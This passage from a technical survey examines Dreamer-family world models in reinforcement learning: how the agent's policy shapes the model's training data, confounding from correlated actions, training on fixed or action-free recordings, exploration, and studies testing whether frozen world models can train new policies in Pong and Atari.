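Dreamer's lead over PlaNet partly reflects the setup of the comparison. The original PlaNet repeated each action two to eight times, depending on the task, but the new comparison fixed this at two. On the cartpole task, a 12-step plan then covered 24 simulator steps instead of 96. On the six tasks from the earlier table, PlaNet's average fell from 816 to 529, while Dreamer averaged 848. The action repeat can't explain the whole drop, because PlaNet's score on the finger task fell from 700 to 495 even though that task had used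 two from the start. Even so, Dreamer's lead on these six tasks looks small against PlaNet with an action repeat tuned to each task, especially as Dreamer had five times as much experience as the original PlaNet.

Dreamer's lead over PlaNet is much clearer on tasks where the reward comes late. On pendulum swing-up, PlaNet scored 3 and Dreamer scored 833. To find out why, Hafner and colleagues varied the length of the imagined rollouts for Dreamer, for a version of Dreamer without a critic, and for PlaNet's planner. Dreamer did well even with short rollouts, and its scores depended less on rollout length. The other two methods don't account for rewards after the rollout ends, and they succeeded mainly on tasks such as walking, where good actions are rewarded quickly. With 20-step rollouts, Dreamer beat both on 16 of the 20 tasks and tied on the other four.

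All three agents used the same world-model design and training loss, so a low score can come from the way an agent uses its model. But the experiment doesn't fully separate that from the quality of the model, because each agent collected its own data. For example, a planner that never gets the pendulum upright collects no frames of an upright pendulum for training its model.

### What the policy does for the world model

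The actor's loss does not update the world model. In Dreamer 1, the gradient passes through the model's equations on its way to the actor, but the model's weights stay fixed during this step. PyTorch's guide to Dreamer 3 describes a similar separation: training detaches the latent states from the model's computation before the rollouts begin. The critic's replay loss in Dreamer 3 can still change the model, as described earlier, but the actor affects it only indirectly. It does so in three ways:

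- It decides which data the agent collects.
- It decides which parts of the state space the model must get right.
- Its actions are correlated with what it sees.

**Data collection.** Dreamer 1 begins with five episodes of random actions. It then runs the current actor for one episode after every 100 training updates, with some noise added to the actions. By the end of 5 million steps, only about one in a thousand of the collected episodes is random. As the actor improves, it reaches situations that random actions would hardly ever produce, such as a long rally in Pong, and the model can learn from them. PlaNet's planner also collects data for its model. On three of the six tasks, data from random actions alone was not enough.

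The agent may be able to improve with a model that is accurate only in the situations its current policy brings about. If the actor learns to exploit a model error in those situations, it will try the same thing in the real environment, and the resulting frames will help correct the model. Lu and colleagues suggest that the model may therefore work mainly as a local data augmentor, which generates extra experience close to what the current policy does. They tested this idea by stopping model updates partway through training, and the results supported it only partly.

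**Correlated actions.** Rezende and colleagues devised the bear game to show how a policy's behaviour can mislead a model. Suppose the recorded agent hugs 95% of the teddies it meets and 5% of the grizzlies. A model that sees only the actions and the final reward will learn that "visit, then hug" earns

0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−0.5) = 0.925,

when the true average for an agent that always hugs is 0.25. In the recordings, a hug is evidence that the bear was a teddy. The model has learned what tends to happen when this agent chooses to hug, but a planner needs to know what would happen if it hugged regardless. Rezende and colleagues found the same effect in a 3D maze with food placed at random on the left or the right. A model without the missing information was too optimistic about finding food, while a corrected version generated food in about half of its rollouts, as it should.

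An RSSM can avoid the mistake if z records which bear the agent has met. The prior samples the bear before the next action enters the model, so the odds stay even whatever the agent does next. Dreamer's actor also helps, because its only input is {h, z} and it can't react to anything the latent state leaves out. This protection is approximate, because the model later reprocesses the same recordings with different weights and may then keep less information than the actor had.

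The protection can fail when the recorded actions come from a person or another program. Suppose people play Pong and the model's code omits the ball. A player who moves the paddle up usually does so because the ball is heading there, so the model can learn that upward moves lead to successful returns. Its predictions will look good when it receives the players' own actions but go wrong with other actions. Choosing actions at random would break the link between actions and observations, but Rezende and colleagues point out that in complex environments random behaviour needs an enormous amount of data to reach the interesting states.

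## Training the world model with no policy

The actor affects Dreamer's world model mainly through the data it collects, so recordings from other sources, such as human gameplay and episodes of random actions, can replace it. Removing the actor takes little work, but choosing the recordings is harder because no new experience will fill the gaps in them.

### The procedure

Training only the world model takes five steps:

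1. Delete the actor and the critic, including the critic's replay loss.
2. Set aside some complete episodes for testing and load the rest into the replay buffer.
3. Train the encoder, sequence model, prior and decoder with their usual losses.
4. Drop the reward head, or keep it if the recordings include rewards.
5. Test the model on the episodes set aside. It tracks a few real frames, imagines the rest from the recorded actions and decodes its predictions, which one then compares with the real frames.

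The test set needs complete episodes held out from training, because two 64-step sequences from the same episode can share most of their frames. The model computes hₜ from aₜ₋₁, so the data loader has to pair each frame with the action that led to it. If it pairs the frame with the action the player chose in response, that action gives the model information about the frame before the model predicts it.

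In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Guiding World Models with Non-Curated Data*, Zhao, Scannell and colleagues (2025) trained an RSSM with 280 million parameters this way. The recordings had no rewards, came from several kinds of robot and varied in quality. The researchers removed every loss that depends on a task, leaving only image reconstruction and Dreamer 3's dynamics and representation losses. Robots with fewer joints have shorter action vectors, so the researchers padded these with zeros and trained one model for each benchmark.

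Dropping the reward head should do little harm, since Dreamer's latent state depends mostly on reconstruction. One can also add the head later, as Zhao and colleagues did once their agent began to collect experience with rewards. Filling in zeros for missing rewards is a poor substitute because it trains the head to always predict zero reward.

Keeping the reward head makes sense if rewards are available now but won't be later. *Reward-Free Continual Adaptation for Resilient Space Robots* (2026) describes a Dreamer 3 model that learns to predict rewards in simulation so that it can later adapt to changes in the robot without receiving rewards. The simulation randomizes physical conditions so that the learned link between latent states and rewards holds more widely. This pretraining does include an actor and a critic.

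### Dreamer 3 on fixed recordings

Fu, Feng and colleagues (2026) give a full example of the procedure in *Back to Parsimonious Latents*. They built TC-WM, a world model that compresses the features of a pretrained vision network and predicts how those features change. As one of four comparison models, they trained Dreamer 3 offline from a fixed replay buffer. They kept its architecture and losses, changed only its data loading and evaluation, and tested its predictions on held-out recordings.

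The recordings cover nine simulated environments:

| Environment | Source of the recordings |
|---|---|
| Maze (a ball rolls to a goal) | 2,000 random trajectories |
| Wall (moving between two rooms) | 1,920 trajectories with a fixed wall, 10,240 with randomized walls |
| Push-T (pushing a block) | 18,500 expert demonstrations, 20,000 randomized trajectories |
| Lift, Can, Square (robot arm) | 200 demonstrations each by one skilled operator |
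| Reacher, Cheetah, Hopper | Episodes played by trained TD-MPC2 agents |

TD-MPC2 is another agent with a latent world model. In six of the nine environments, all the data came from a skilled person or a trained agent, so policies shaped the data even though the world model was trained without one.

TC-WM predicted images competitively on Lift, Square and Maze, but the comparison models did better on Push-T, Cheetah and Hopper. TC-WM had the lowest error in predicting its own latent states on nearly all tasks. In long rollouts with the robot arm, it predicted contacts, the gripper and object positions more accurately than the comparison models. On Square, where the arm has to fit a part through a tight opening, the predictions of Dreamer 3 and the other comparison models blurred or drifted earlier than TC-WM's.

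The image errors are better for comparing models, since latent errors aren't comparable from one model to another and a low one can be meaningless. For example, when Fu and colleagues removed the loss tying TC-WM's latent state to the vision features, the state collapsed and became trivial to predict, so its latent error was artificially low.

Fu and colleagues also used the models for planning. TC-WM matched the best comparison model on the easier tasks. On the three robot-arm tasks, it was the only model that always beat DINO-WM, which predicts the vision network's features directly.

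These results show that Dreamer 3's world model can be trained and tested without its agent. They don't show how much performance it loses that way, because the study has no Dreamer 3 model that learned alongside an actor. The study also reports Dreamer 3's results only as graphs and sample images. TC-WM had another advantage because its losses explicitly tied part of the latent state to the robot's joint positions and similar readings. All the models received these readings, but Dreamer 3 has no such loss.

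### What random actions cover

If no policy is available, the simplest way to collect data is to act at random. Hafner and colleagues tested this in the PlaNet paper. Their usual agent collects new episodes by planning with its current model, and they compared it with a version that collects all its episodes with random actions. Both used the planner when tested. Collecting data by planning improved results on all six tasks, and it was necessary for swinging up the pole on a cart, spinning an object with a finger and walking. The agent could learn the other three tasks (the reaching arm, the running cheetah and the ball in a cup) from random data.

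A likely reason is that random actions rarely produce the situations that matter for the harder tasks. If a randomly moving paddle in Pong returns one ball in five, it will return five in a row only once in 3,125 attempts. A model trained on these games could still learn very well how the ball bounces off a wall.

Hao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Motion Simulator Pushing the Limit of World Models in Reinforcement Learning*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They measured prediction error instead of an agent's score. They trained one version of Dreamer 3's RSSM by the original method, on the experience in Dreamer's replay buffer, and another separately on random data, in which each action is drawn independently from all possible actions. In the test, each model received one or five real steps to set its latent state, then made predictions from a fixed list of actions. The error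 is the mean squared difference between the predicted and true physical states (the robot's positions and velocities) over the whole prediction.

The researchers used two kinds of test data, one with random actions and one with actions chosen by trained TD-MPC2 agents. The table gives the errors after five real steps.

| Robot and steps predicted | Random test actions: Dreamer's data | Random test actions: random data | TD-MPC2 test actions: Dreamer's data | TD-MPC2 test actions: random data |
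|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, 16 | 6.53 | 0.19 | 4.89 | 11.13 |
| Cheetah, 100 | 5.85 | 0.23 | 9.43 | 4.56 |
| Reacher, 16 | 0.108 | 0.097 | 0.051 | 0.049 |
| Reacher, 100 | 0.174 | 0.099 | 0.080 | 0.057 |
| Acrobot, 16 | 0.94 | 0.10 | – | – |
| Acrobot, 100 | 4.90 | 4.93 | – | – |

The table leaves out the acrobot results for TD-MPC2 actions because the published figures for the two models are identical to four decimal places. Two separately trained models are unlikely to match so closely, so this is probably a copying error.

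Hao and colleagues conclude that models trained on random data are generally more accurate and generalise better. The evidence is strong when the test actions are also random. On the cheetah, training on random data cut the error in this test by a factor of 34 at 16 steps and 25 at 100, but the test favours the model trained on random data. Testing on a TD-MPC2 agent's behaviour is fairer, since neither model had trained on it, and the results are mixed. After five real steps, the model trained on random data had a lower error in three of the four comparisons, but its error on the cheetah at 16 steps was more than twice as high. After only one real step, the model trained on Dreamer's data had the lower error in all four. The tables give no error bars.

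The two studies are compatible. Both include the cheetah and the reaching arm, and PlaNet could also learn both from random data. The studies also measure different things. Average prediction error depends mostly on common situations, and random data includes the results of many different actions there. A trained actor tends to repeat the same actions in the same situations, which leaves the model few examples of the alternatives. PlaNet's score, however, can depend on rare situations, such as a pole that is nearly upright, and a model with a low average error can still be wrong about those.

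Hao and colleagues ran into this limit with their model, MoSim, whose structure follows the equations of rigid-body motion. On the reaching arm, its error after 100 steps was 0.0009, against 0.0988 for the RSSM. Both models had learned from random data, so most of the RSSM's error there must have come from the model or its training method. But when they trained a policy for the cheetah entirely inside MoSim, its score levelled off at around 100 out of 1,000 and could then fall. The policy had begun to produce movements unlike those in the random data, and MoSim predicted these new movements poorly. MoSim's predictions were also stable for only about 100 steps, too few to learn the task.

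The researchers used a separate network to estimate how common each state was in the training data, and penalized the policy for entering unusual states. The policy's score then stopped declining and passed its earlier maximum. In another experiment, they kept updating MoSim with new data and predicted only one step at a time from real states. The agent then did better than Dreamer 3 on the cheetah within 500,000 steps. When MoSim received no new data, the same method improved at first and then collapsed.

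Zhao and colleagues found a similar problem with recordings from mixed sources. Simply continuing to train their pretrained RSSM on a new task often failed to speed up learning. In a task where a robot arm has to put an object on a shelf, the agent's early experience looked very different from the recordings. The model could be inaccurate in these new situations, and further training on a narrow set of early failures could make it forget what it had learned. Imagined rollouts also started from those failures, so they seldom reached a reward.

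To address this, the researchers kept using the old recordings. They selected episodes whose first frame resembled the new task, as judged by the model's encoder, and mixed them into training. They also trained a policy to imitate these episodes and let it control the robot part of the time. With 150,000 steps of new experience per task, this agent's combined score on 72 tasks was nearly twice that of Dreamer 3 trained from scratch. Some of the gain came from the imitation policy, so the result doesn't measure the value of the pretrained model alone.

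### Exploring without a task

An exploration policy can collect more varied data than random actions without needing a task. *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues, 2020) introduced Plan2Explore, which looks for situations where more data would improve the model. It adds an ensemble of five small networks to Dreamer's world model. Each network uses the latent state and an action to predict the features that the encoder will extract from the next frame.

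The reward for exploring is the variance of the five predictions:

D(s, a) = 1/(K − 1) Σₖ (μₖ(s, a) − μ̄)².

Here K is the number of networks, μₖ is the prediction of network k, and μ̄ is the average prediction. The networks' predictions tend to differ in situations that are missing from the data. For example, one feature might be 1 if the ball goes up and 0 if it goes down. In an unfamiliar situation, the five networks might predict 0.1, 0.9, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.4, which gives a variance of 0.095. More data from that situation brings the predictions closer together, which lowers the reward.

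Prediction error would be a worse guide because it stays high when events are truly random, so an agent that pursued it could keep watching such events forever. For a ball that is equally likely to go up or down, the squared error stays at 0.25 however much data the agent collects, while the variance between the models' predictions falls to zero.

Sekar and colleagues derive this reward from the idea of information gain, which measures how much the next observation is expected to reveal about the model's correct parameters w:

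I(x′; w | s, a) = H(x′ | s, a) − H(x′ | w, s, a).

In this formula, x′ stands for the features of the next frame and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is the total uncertainty about the features, and the second is the uncertainty that would remain if w were known. Plan2Explore treats the second term as constant, so the most informative action is the one for which the networks' predictions differ most. The variance is a simple approximation of this difference.

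The agent repeatedly trains the world model and the ensemble on all the data collected so far, trains an exploration policy in imagined rollouts with D as the reward, and runs that policy in the real environment to collect more data. *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (2019) had already used disagreement as a reward, but its agent acts first and then trains the ensemble on the experience it has collected. Plan2Explore can estimate disagreement several steps ahead, so its policy can seek out situations it has never reached.

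Sekar and colleagues tested the world model by supplying a reward function only after exploration. They used it to label the stored episodes, trained a reward head on the labels, and trained a new policy inside the world model without collecting new data. The agents saw only images. Plan2Explore generally did better than random actions and other exploration methods, and came close to a Dreamer agent that had received the task's rewards all along. It beat that agent on a task where a one-legged robot has to hop.

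The cheetah tasks provide the most useful comparison for choosing training data. Data that Dreamer collected while learning to run forward was reused to train policies for running backward, flipping forward and flipping backward. These policies scored about as badly as those trained on data from random exploration, while Plan2Explore's data worked well for all four tasks. Data from a skilled policy can therefore leave out much of what other tasks require, even with the same robot in the same surroundings. The experiments used three training runs per task and measured the new policies' scores, not the world model's prediction errors.

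Plan2Explore has no task, but its explorer is still a policy, with an actor and a critic trained in imagination. The explorer's actions affect which data is collected, just as a task policy's would, so unusual situations may be overrepresented. One way to separate the world model from the explorer is to collect a dataset with the explorer, delete the explorer, and train a new world model on the stored episodes. The robot system in *Learning to See through Action* (2026) explores for a different purpose, using a world model's curiosity signal to find images that will improve a separate vision model.

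### When an action reveals the situation

A model can learn the wrong effect of an action even from a large and varied dataset, as in the bear game. We can calculate the size of the error for a Pong model whose latent state omits the ball. Suppose the ball is equally likely to arrive in the upper or lower half of the screen, and the paddle returns it only if it moves to that half. A good player does this 90% of the time.

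In the recordings, a paddle that moves up returns the ball with probability

(0.5 × 0.9 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9.

The model learns this figure for "up", and the same one for "down". But if someone decides to move up without looking at the ball, the chance of a return is

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5.

Statisticians call this confounding. The ball's position affects both the action and the outcome, but it is missing from the model. In a medical example from Rezende and colleagues, healthy patients are the ones who go home, so a model could learn that leaving hospital makes people healthier.

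More recordings of the same player won't help, and held-out episodes won't reveal the problem, since the true frequency in both is 0.9. A better check is to test the model on episodes with random actions, where only half the moves will be right.

Adding random actions to the training data reduces the error but doesn't remove it. If coin tosses replace the player's moves 20% of the time, the share of correct moves falls to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82, and the model will predict a return with probability 0.82.

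Another method weights each recorded move by its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. For a coin-tossing player, correct moves get a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 and wrong moves get 0.5/0.1 = 5. The weighted share of returns is then 0.5, the correct value. But this method requires knowing how likely each recorded move was, and Rezende and colleagues point out that it means refitting the model for each new policy. A few rare moves can also get very large weights, which makes the estimates unreliable.

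As in the bear game, the best remedy is a latent state that includes what the player reacted to, here the ball. The model still needs examples of "up" both when the ball is high and when it is low. Recordings of human play carry a further risk because the person may have seen the game at full resolution or heard its sound, while the model receives only small, silent images.

Dreamer 4 keeps the policy's task hidden from the world model, which Hafner and colleagues call crucial for avoiding causal confusion.

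The second safeguard concerns the choice of training sequences. To train the policy, Hafner and colleagues use a mixture in which half the sequences are a uniform sample of all the recordings and the other half show players completing one of the tasks. The policy learns to imitate only the successful half, and the dynamics model learns only from the uniform half. They do this to prevent optimistic predictions. Suppose that one attempt in five at a difficult jump succeeds. If the dynamics model learned from both halves, it would see success in

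0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1 = 60%

of the attempts, and would predict success three times too often. Their table of design choices doesn't include either safeguard, so it is unclear how much each one improves the predictions.

The same concern applies to the recordings that Fu and colleagues made with TD-MPC2. For Reacher, Cheetah and Hopper, they kept an episode only if its return was above a threshold, usually three quarters of the median. This filter removes the worst failures, such as a hopper that falls over early. A model trained on the remaining episodes may underestimate how often the robot falls, and testing it on held-out episodes that passed the same filter would not reveal the error.

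### Recordings without actions

Most video on the internet has no record of the actions taken in it, such as a player's key presses or a robot's motor movements. A world model can still learn from this video what tends to happen next, but it needs some video with recorded actions to learn what each action does. To test how much it needs, Hafner and colleagues trained Dreamer 4's world model on all 2,541 hours of their Minecraft video, giving the model the actions for only part of the video and the learned placeholder for the rest.

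They then gave each model real actions from held-out recordings and compared the next 16 predicted frames with the true ones. They measured image accuracy by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) and structural similarity (SSIM), which compares local patterns of brightness and contrast. On both scales, 0% is the accuracy of a model trained with no actions and 100% is that of a model trained with all the actions.

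| Recordings with actions | PSNR | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| 10 hours | 53% | 75% |
| 100 hours | 85% | 100% |
| All 2,541 hours | 100% | 100% |

Action labels for only 4% of the video gave the model most of the benefit of labelling all of it. The labelled hours came from the start of the dataset, so they covered fewer players and worlds than a random sample would have.

The percentages measure the benefit of actions, not overall accuracy. If the PSNR were 20 decibels with no actions and 24 with all of them, a score of 85% would mean 23.4 decibels. The test also covers only 0.8 seconds of play, which is long enough to show whether the view turns when the player moves the mouse but too short for most of what happens in Minecraft.

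In a second experiment, Hafner and colleagues supplied actions only for the Overworld, the part of Minecraft with forests, deserts and oceans. The model also saw video without actions from two other dimensions, the Nether and the End, which have different landscapes, blocks and items. When tested there with real actions, the model reached 76% of the possible gain in PSNR and 80% in SSIM. The unlabelled video was important, because an earlier model that had never seen the Nether predicted poorly there.

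The mouse and keyboard work much the same in all three dimensions, so the model had to apply familiar controls to new scenery. Learning new controls, such as those of another robot, would be a harder test. An RSSM could use the same kind of placeholder, but its z would then have to carry the effect of the missing action as well as everything else that h can't predict. In Pong, the agent's own paddle would seem to move at random whenever the action was missing. The model would need enough labelled games to learn that the agent controls the paddle.

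## Testing the world model apart from its agent

Anyone who wants to use a world model without its agent needs to know whether the agent's good score means the model is accurate. Hafner and colleagues make that inference in the Dreamer 2 paper, where they present the agent's human-level performance on Atari as "demonstrating the high accuracy of its learned world model".

### What an agent's score says about its model

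That inference holds for the predictions that Dreamer 2's actor learned from, which are a narrow selection. Every rollout lasts 15 steps and starts from a state that the encoder computed from real frames. Dreamer 2 repeats each action for four frames, so a rollout covers 60 frames, or about one second of play. The score is therefore evidence about short predictions that stay close to the agent's recent play and come from a model that is still learning.

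*General agents need world models*, by Richens, Everitt and Abel, proves that an agent must have learned to predict its environment if it can handle a wide range of goals that each take several steps. We can conclude little from this about a Pong agent, because it has a single goal. The proof also extracts the model from the agent's policy, so it doesn't show that a separate world-model network is accurate.

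### New policies inside frozen models

In July 2026, Lu and colleagues published a direct test. They reproduced five agents: Dreamer 3, TWISTER, STORM, Simulus and DIAMOND. DIAMOND predicts images directly by removing noise. Each agent learned Pong from 100,000 steps, or about two hours of play, the budget of the Atari100K benchmark.

The researchers then froze each world model and trained a new policy from scratch entirely inside it, using the original agent's learning method. After training, each policy played 20 real games. The table gives the average scores.

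| Agent | Type of world model | Original policy | New policy from the frozen model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer 3 | RSSM | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | Diffusion, in pixels | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | Transformer | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | Discrete image tokens | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | Transformer | 18.7 | −21.0 |

Random play scores about −20.7, so the new policies for Dreamer 3 and STORM had learned nothing useful. The other three won some points but lost heavily. A score of −9.6 means losing by roughly 11–21, while the original DIAMOND agent won about 21–1.

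Lu and colleagues repeated the test on all 26 games of Atari100K for every agent except DIAMOND, which would have needed more than two weeks per game on one graphics card. Dreamer 3's new policy scored lower than the original in 23 games, tied in two and scored higher in one. The ties are uninformative because neither policy scored at all in Freeway, and both got only the small first reward in Private Eye. The new policies for TWISTER and Simulus each scored lower in 22 games, and STORM's scored lower in all 26.

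The gap varies a lot. In Boxing, Dreamer 3 fell from 82.7 to −0.7, but Simulus fell only from 97.0 to 67.1. In Bank Heist, TWISTER lost 5% of its score. Dreamer 3's new policies beat the standard score for random play in 20 of the 26 games. Pong is one of the five where they did worse than random, so its result understates what a policy can usually learn from a frozen Dreamer 3 model.

### Is the model or the policy learner at fault?

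The new policy's score depends on the learning method as well as on the model. In a second test, Lu and colleagues trained the same standard image-based policy inside each frozen model. DIAMOND's model scored −19.7 with this policy, worse than the −9.6 it scored with DIAMOND's own method. TWISTER's model did better with the standard policy, scoring −8.4 instead of −13.3. Chance may explain part of these differences.

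STORM's odd results suggest a problem with the policy. In 13 of the 26 games, its new policy scored exactly zero in all 20 test episodes. Random play scores above zero in 12 of those games, and gets 10,780 points in Crazy Climber. A policy that repeats one useless action could produce such results. The model may still be the cause, since a policy can't learn which actions are better from a model that barely responds to them. But a failure of the learning method would produce the same zeros.

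A useful control would be to train the same learner from scratch in the real game for the same number of updates. If it also failed there, the frozen model would not be the main problem. Lu and colleagues don't report such a control. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) argues that the core metric for a world model should be the real-world success of a policy trained inside it, and also calls for a traditional simulator as an absolute baseline. Hafner and colleagues included that kind of baseline for PlaNet by running its planner in the true simulator as well as in the learned model.

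Lu and colleagues trained each agent only once, so their error bars show variation between games but not between training runs. For four of the agents, though, the gap is large compared with the likely variation between runs. It is 29 to 40 points on a scale that spans 42, and when Lu and colleagues later trained several models three times each, the standard deviation between runs was at most about 10 points.

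The Pong result for Dreamer 3 is weaker evidence. Its agent was already losing, so its score could fall by only 15.5 points to the minimum. It was losing because the data budget was small, not because the reproduction was faulty; the published score at this budget is also low, at −4. With 25 times as many steps, Dreamer 3 averages 16 in Pong, according to *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), and with 200 million frames it reaches 20. Lu and colleagues did not freeze a model trained on that much data. Such a model would have seen many more rallies, and a new policy might learn much more from it.

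### An outside controller

Lu and colleagues also tested the models without training a policy in them. They connected a publicly available policy, trained on real Pong, to each frozen model. For 512 steps, the policy chose an action based on the latest generated frame, and the model generated the next frame. There is no real game to compare this closed-loop rollout with, because the policy's actions depend on the generated frames. The researchers inspected the videos for events that can't happen in Pong.

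All five models failed visibly. In the examples shown, the ball vanishes in Dreamer 3's rollout and the player's paddle vanishes in DIAMOND's. TWISTER's ball interacts with the paddle in an impossible way, and Simulus's ball reverses direction for no reason. In STORM's rollout, the paddle doesn't respond properly to the actions. Lu and colleagues note that these failures recur across model designs.

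These errors can't come from a bad policy learner, so they strengthen the case against the models. The outside policy also mattered, since the same models produced visually consistent rollouts with their original policies, as expected if a model is accurate mainly for the behaviour of the agent it learned with.

The test is qualitative, however, because Lu and colleagues show short excerpts and don't count how often each failure happens or how soon. A rollout of 512 steps is also 34 times as long as the ones Dreamer 3 uses to train its actor, so an error near the end wouldn't have affected the original agent. *WorldModelGym*, a benchmark from the AI company Reka, makes the test quantitative by measuring how much of its real performance an agent keeps when it sees the model's predictions instead of the real environment.

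### Accurate only near the current policy?

Lu and colleagues suggest that the gap comes from Dyna-style training, in which the agent and the model keep learning together. New data keeps correcting the model near the current policy, but a new policy trained from scratch inside the final model gets no such corrections.

There is theory behind this. Wang, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2022), in *Live in the Moment*, derive an upper limit on the difference between a policy's return in the real environment and its return in the model. The first term of that limit is

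2 γ r_max E[ D_TV( T(s′ | s, a), T̂(s′ | s, a) ) ].

Here r_max is the largest possible reward, T gives the true probabilities of the next state, and T̂ gives the model's. D_TV is the total variation distance between them. If the ball goes up 90% of the time and the model predicts 50%, the distance is 0.4. The average E covers only the states and actions that the current policy produces in the real environment. Errors elsewhere don't affect this term until a new policy reaches those states and actions.

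The theory specifies where a model needs to be accurate but doesn't guarantee that it will be. Wang and colleagues measured the model errors of MBPO, an agent that trains on short model rollouts, in simulated robot tasks. The model had a low average error on data from all the agent's past policies but a higher error on data from the newest one. Even a continually updated model can therefore be less accurate on data from the current policy than on earlier data. Training the model to convergence didn't help much, but giving more weight to data from policies similar to the current one improved the agent's learning speed and final score.

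*Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (Kieto, 2026) found the same pattern in a battle game where two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's towers. The world model first learned from games played by other programs, and it predicted the number of destroyed towers correctly on games like those. On games played by the policy that later trained inside it, the model predicted 1.79 times as many destroyed towers as there were. Further training on the policy's own recent games reduced this ratio to 1.16.

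Kieto then froze the older and newer models and trained the same starting policy inside each, with two runs per model. That policy had won 53% of its real games from the favoured side of the map. After 40 updates, it won 49.0% with the older model and 58.2% with the newer one. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 3.5 to 14.7 percentage points. Because the learning method was the same, this is cleaner evidence about the model than the Pong scores. But Kieto's model is very different from Dreamer's, since it tracks 206 separate game units and includes some hand-written rules.

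### Freezing the model during training

Lu and colleagues tested their explanation by stopping model updates partway through training while the agent kept collecting data and improving its policy. All runs continued to 1.5 times the normal training budget. If the agents depend on constant model updates, freezing the model should lower the final score, and freezing it earlier should lower it more.

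| Agent | Never frozen | Frozen at 50% of the normal budget | Frozen at 75% | Frozen at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer 3 | 1.0 | −19.0 | −21.0 | −21.0 |
| TWISTER | 21.0 | 19.2 | 7.4 | 8.8 |
| DIAMOND | 20.8 | 16.2 | 14.5 | 11.4 |
| STORM | 20.4 | −7.2 | 11.6 | 20.0 |
| Simulus | 14.8 | 20.5 | 18.2 | 18.9 |

Dreamer 3 fits the first prediction best, because freezing its model at any stage ruined the agent. DIAMOND and TWISTER also did worse with a frozen model, but early freezing hurt them less than late freezing, the opposite of the second prediction. Only STORM matched the second prediction, and its model could be frozen at the normal end of training with almost no drop in score. Simulus did better with a frozen model than with a continually updated one. Lu and colleagues conclude that continual updating explains only part of the gap. They give a single score for each condition,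 without error bars, so the smaller differences may be noise.

After the normal amount of training, STORM's existing policy still scored 20.0 when it continued learning with a frozen model, but a new policy trained from scratch in a frozen STORM model scored −21.0 (last column). For Simulus, the two scores are 18.9 and −11.6. DIAMOND and TWISTER also show gaps of more than 20 points. These frozen models were good enough to maintain a competent policy, but not to train one from scratch.

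One possible reason is that the existing policy kept playing the real game, so its imagined rollouts could start from new real situations, many of them from good play. A new policy has to reach good play through the model's predictions. Dreamer 3 is the exception, since its frozen model could not sustain even the modest skill its agent already had.

### Extra weight on the ball

The vanishing ball suggested a remedy. Lu and colleagues added a term to the training loss that measures the reconstruction error in the region of the ball alone:

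L_ball = Σ m (x − x̂)² / max(1, Σ m).

The mask m is 1 for image values that belong to the ball and 0 for all others. An image-segmentation model produced the masks from recorded frames, and neither the world model nor the policy uses them after training. Dividing by the size of the region makes a small ball count as much as a large one. A weight λ scales the whole term.

For Dreamer 3, the researchers also multiply the term by the number of values in an image (12,288), to match the scale of its ordinary image loss. In the earlier example of a one-pixel white ball on a black background, leaving out the ball added only 1.5 nats to the loss. With λ = 0.1, the new term adds 0.1 × 12,288, or about 1,229.

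To test this, they trained each world model without an agent, on 100,000 recorded steps of Pong played by their DIAMOND agent. They trained three models with the ball term and three without it, then trained the standard image-based policy inside each frozen model. They tried three values of λ for each design and chose the one with the best average score in the real game. They repeated the experiment with recordings from their STORM agent. The table shows the results for the chosen λ on both sets of recordings.

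| World model | Chosen λ | DIAMOND's recordings: without → with ball term | STORM's recordings: without → with ball term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer 3 | 0.1 | −19.2 → −13.4 | −18.6 → −20.2 |
| DIAMOND | 0.01 | −9.6 → −1.0 | −19.7 → −17.4 |
| TWISTER | 1.0 | −20.3 → −8.3 | −21.0 → −21.0 |
| Simulus | 0.01 | −16.8 → −5.1 | 1.0 → 2.8 |
| STORM | 0.01 | −21.0 → −21.0 | −21.0 → −21.0 |

On DIAMOND's recordings, the ball term raised the scores of four models by 6 to 12 points. But Lu and colleagues chose λ using the same scores they report. When scores vary this much between runs, the best of three settings will tend to look good by luck. On STORM's recordings, which are a fairer test of the chosen values, the gains mostly disappear. Two models improve by about two points, two don't change and Dreamer 3 gets slightly worse.

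Other values of λ did help on STORM's recordings, so the remedy may work if someone tunes λ for each dataset, but it is easy to choose a bad value. On DIAMOND's recordings, Dreamer 3 scored −21.0 with λ at either 0.01 or 1.0, which is worse than with no ball term.

The closed-loop videos offer some independent support. With the ball term, Dreamer 3's ball stays visible and bounces off the paddle along a plausible path. DIAMOND and TWISTER also improve, with occasional errors. Simulus does not clearly improve, perhaps because the term trained only the part that encodes images, not the part that predicts. STORM's main problem is its response to actions, which a sharper ball doesn't fix. The method requires someone to know in advance which objects matter, and it can't mark a game rule that has no location in the image.

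The choice of recordings sometimes mattered more than the ball term. Without that term, a policy trained in Simulus's model scored −16.8 when the model was trained on DIAMOND's recordings and 1.0 when it was trained on STORM's. A score of 1.0 means that the policy, trained entirely inside a frozen model, beat the computer opponent on average, so the Pong study's findings do not reflect a fixed limit on learned models.

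### Evidence from other models

As of early December 2026, there seems to be no direct replication of the Pong study and no published reply to it. Hao and colleagues had earlier found that Dreamer 3's scores do not necessarily reflect how well its model predicts, but two researchers worked on both studies.

*Understanding the limits of latent world models* (October 2026) is the closest independent test. It covers Dreamer 3, TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel on three simple control tasks, with four training runs each. The models predicted the results of random actions, and the researchers compared each predicted latent state with the one the model inferred from real observations. In one version of the cart-pole swing-up task, TD-MPC2 scored 865, although its predictions 30 steps ahead accounted for only 5% of the variation in the latent states.

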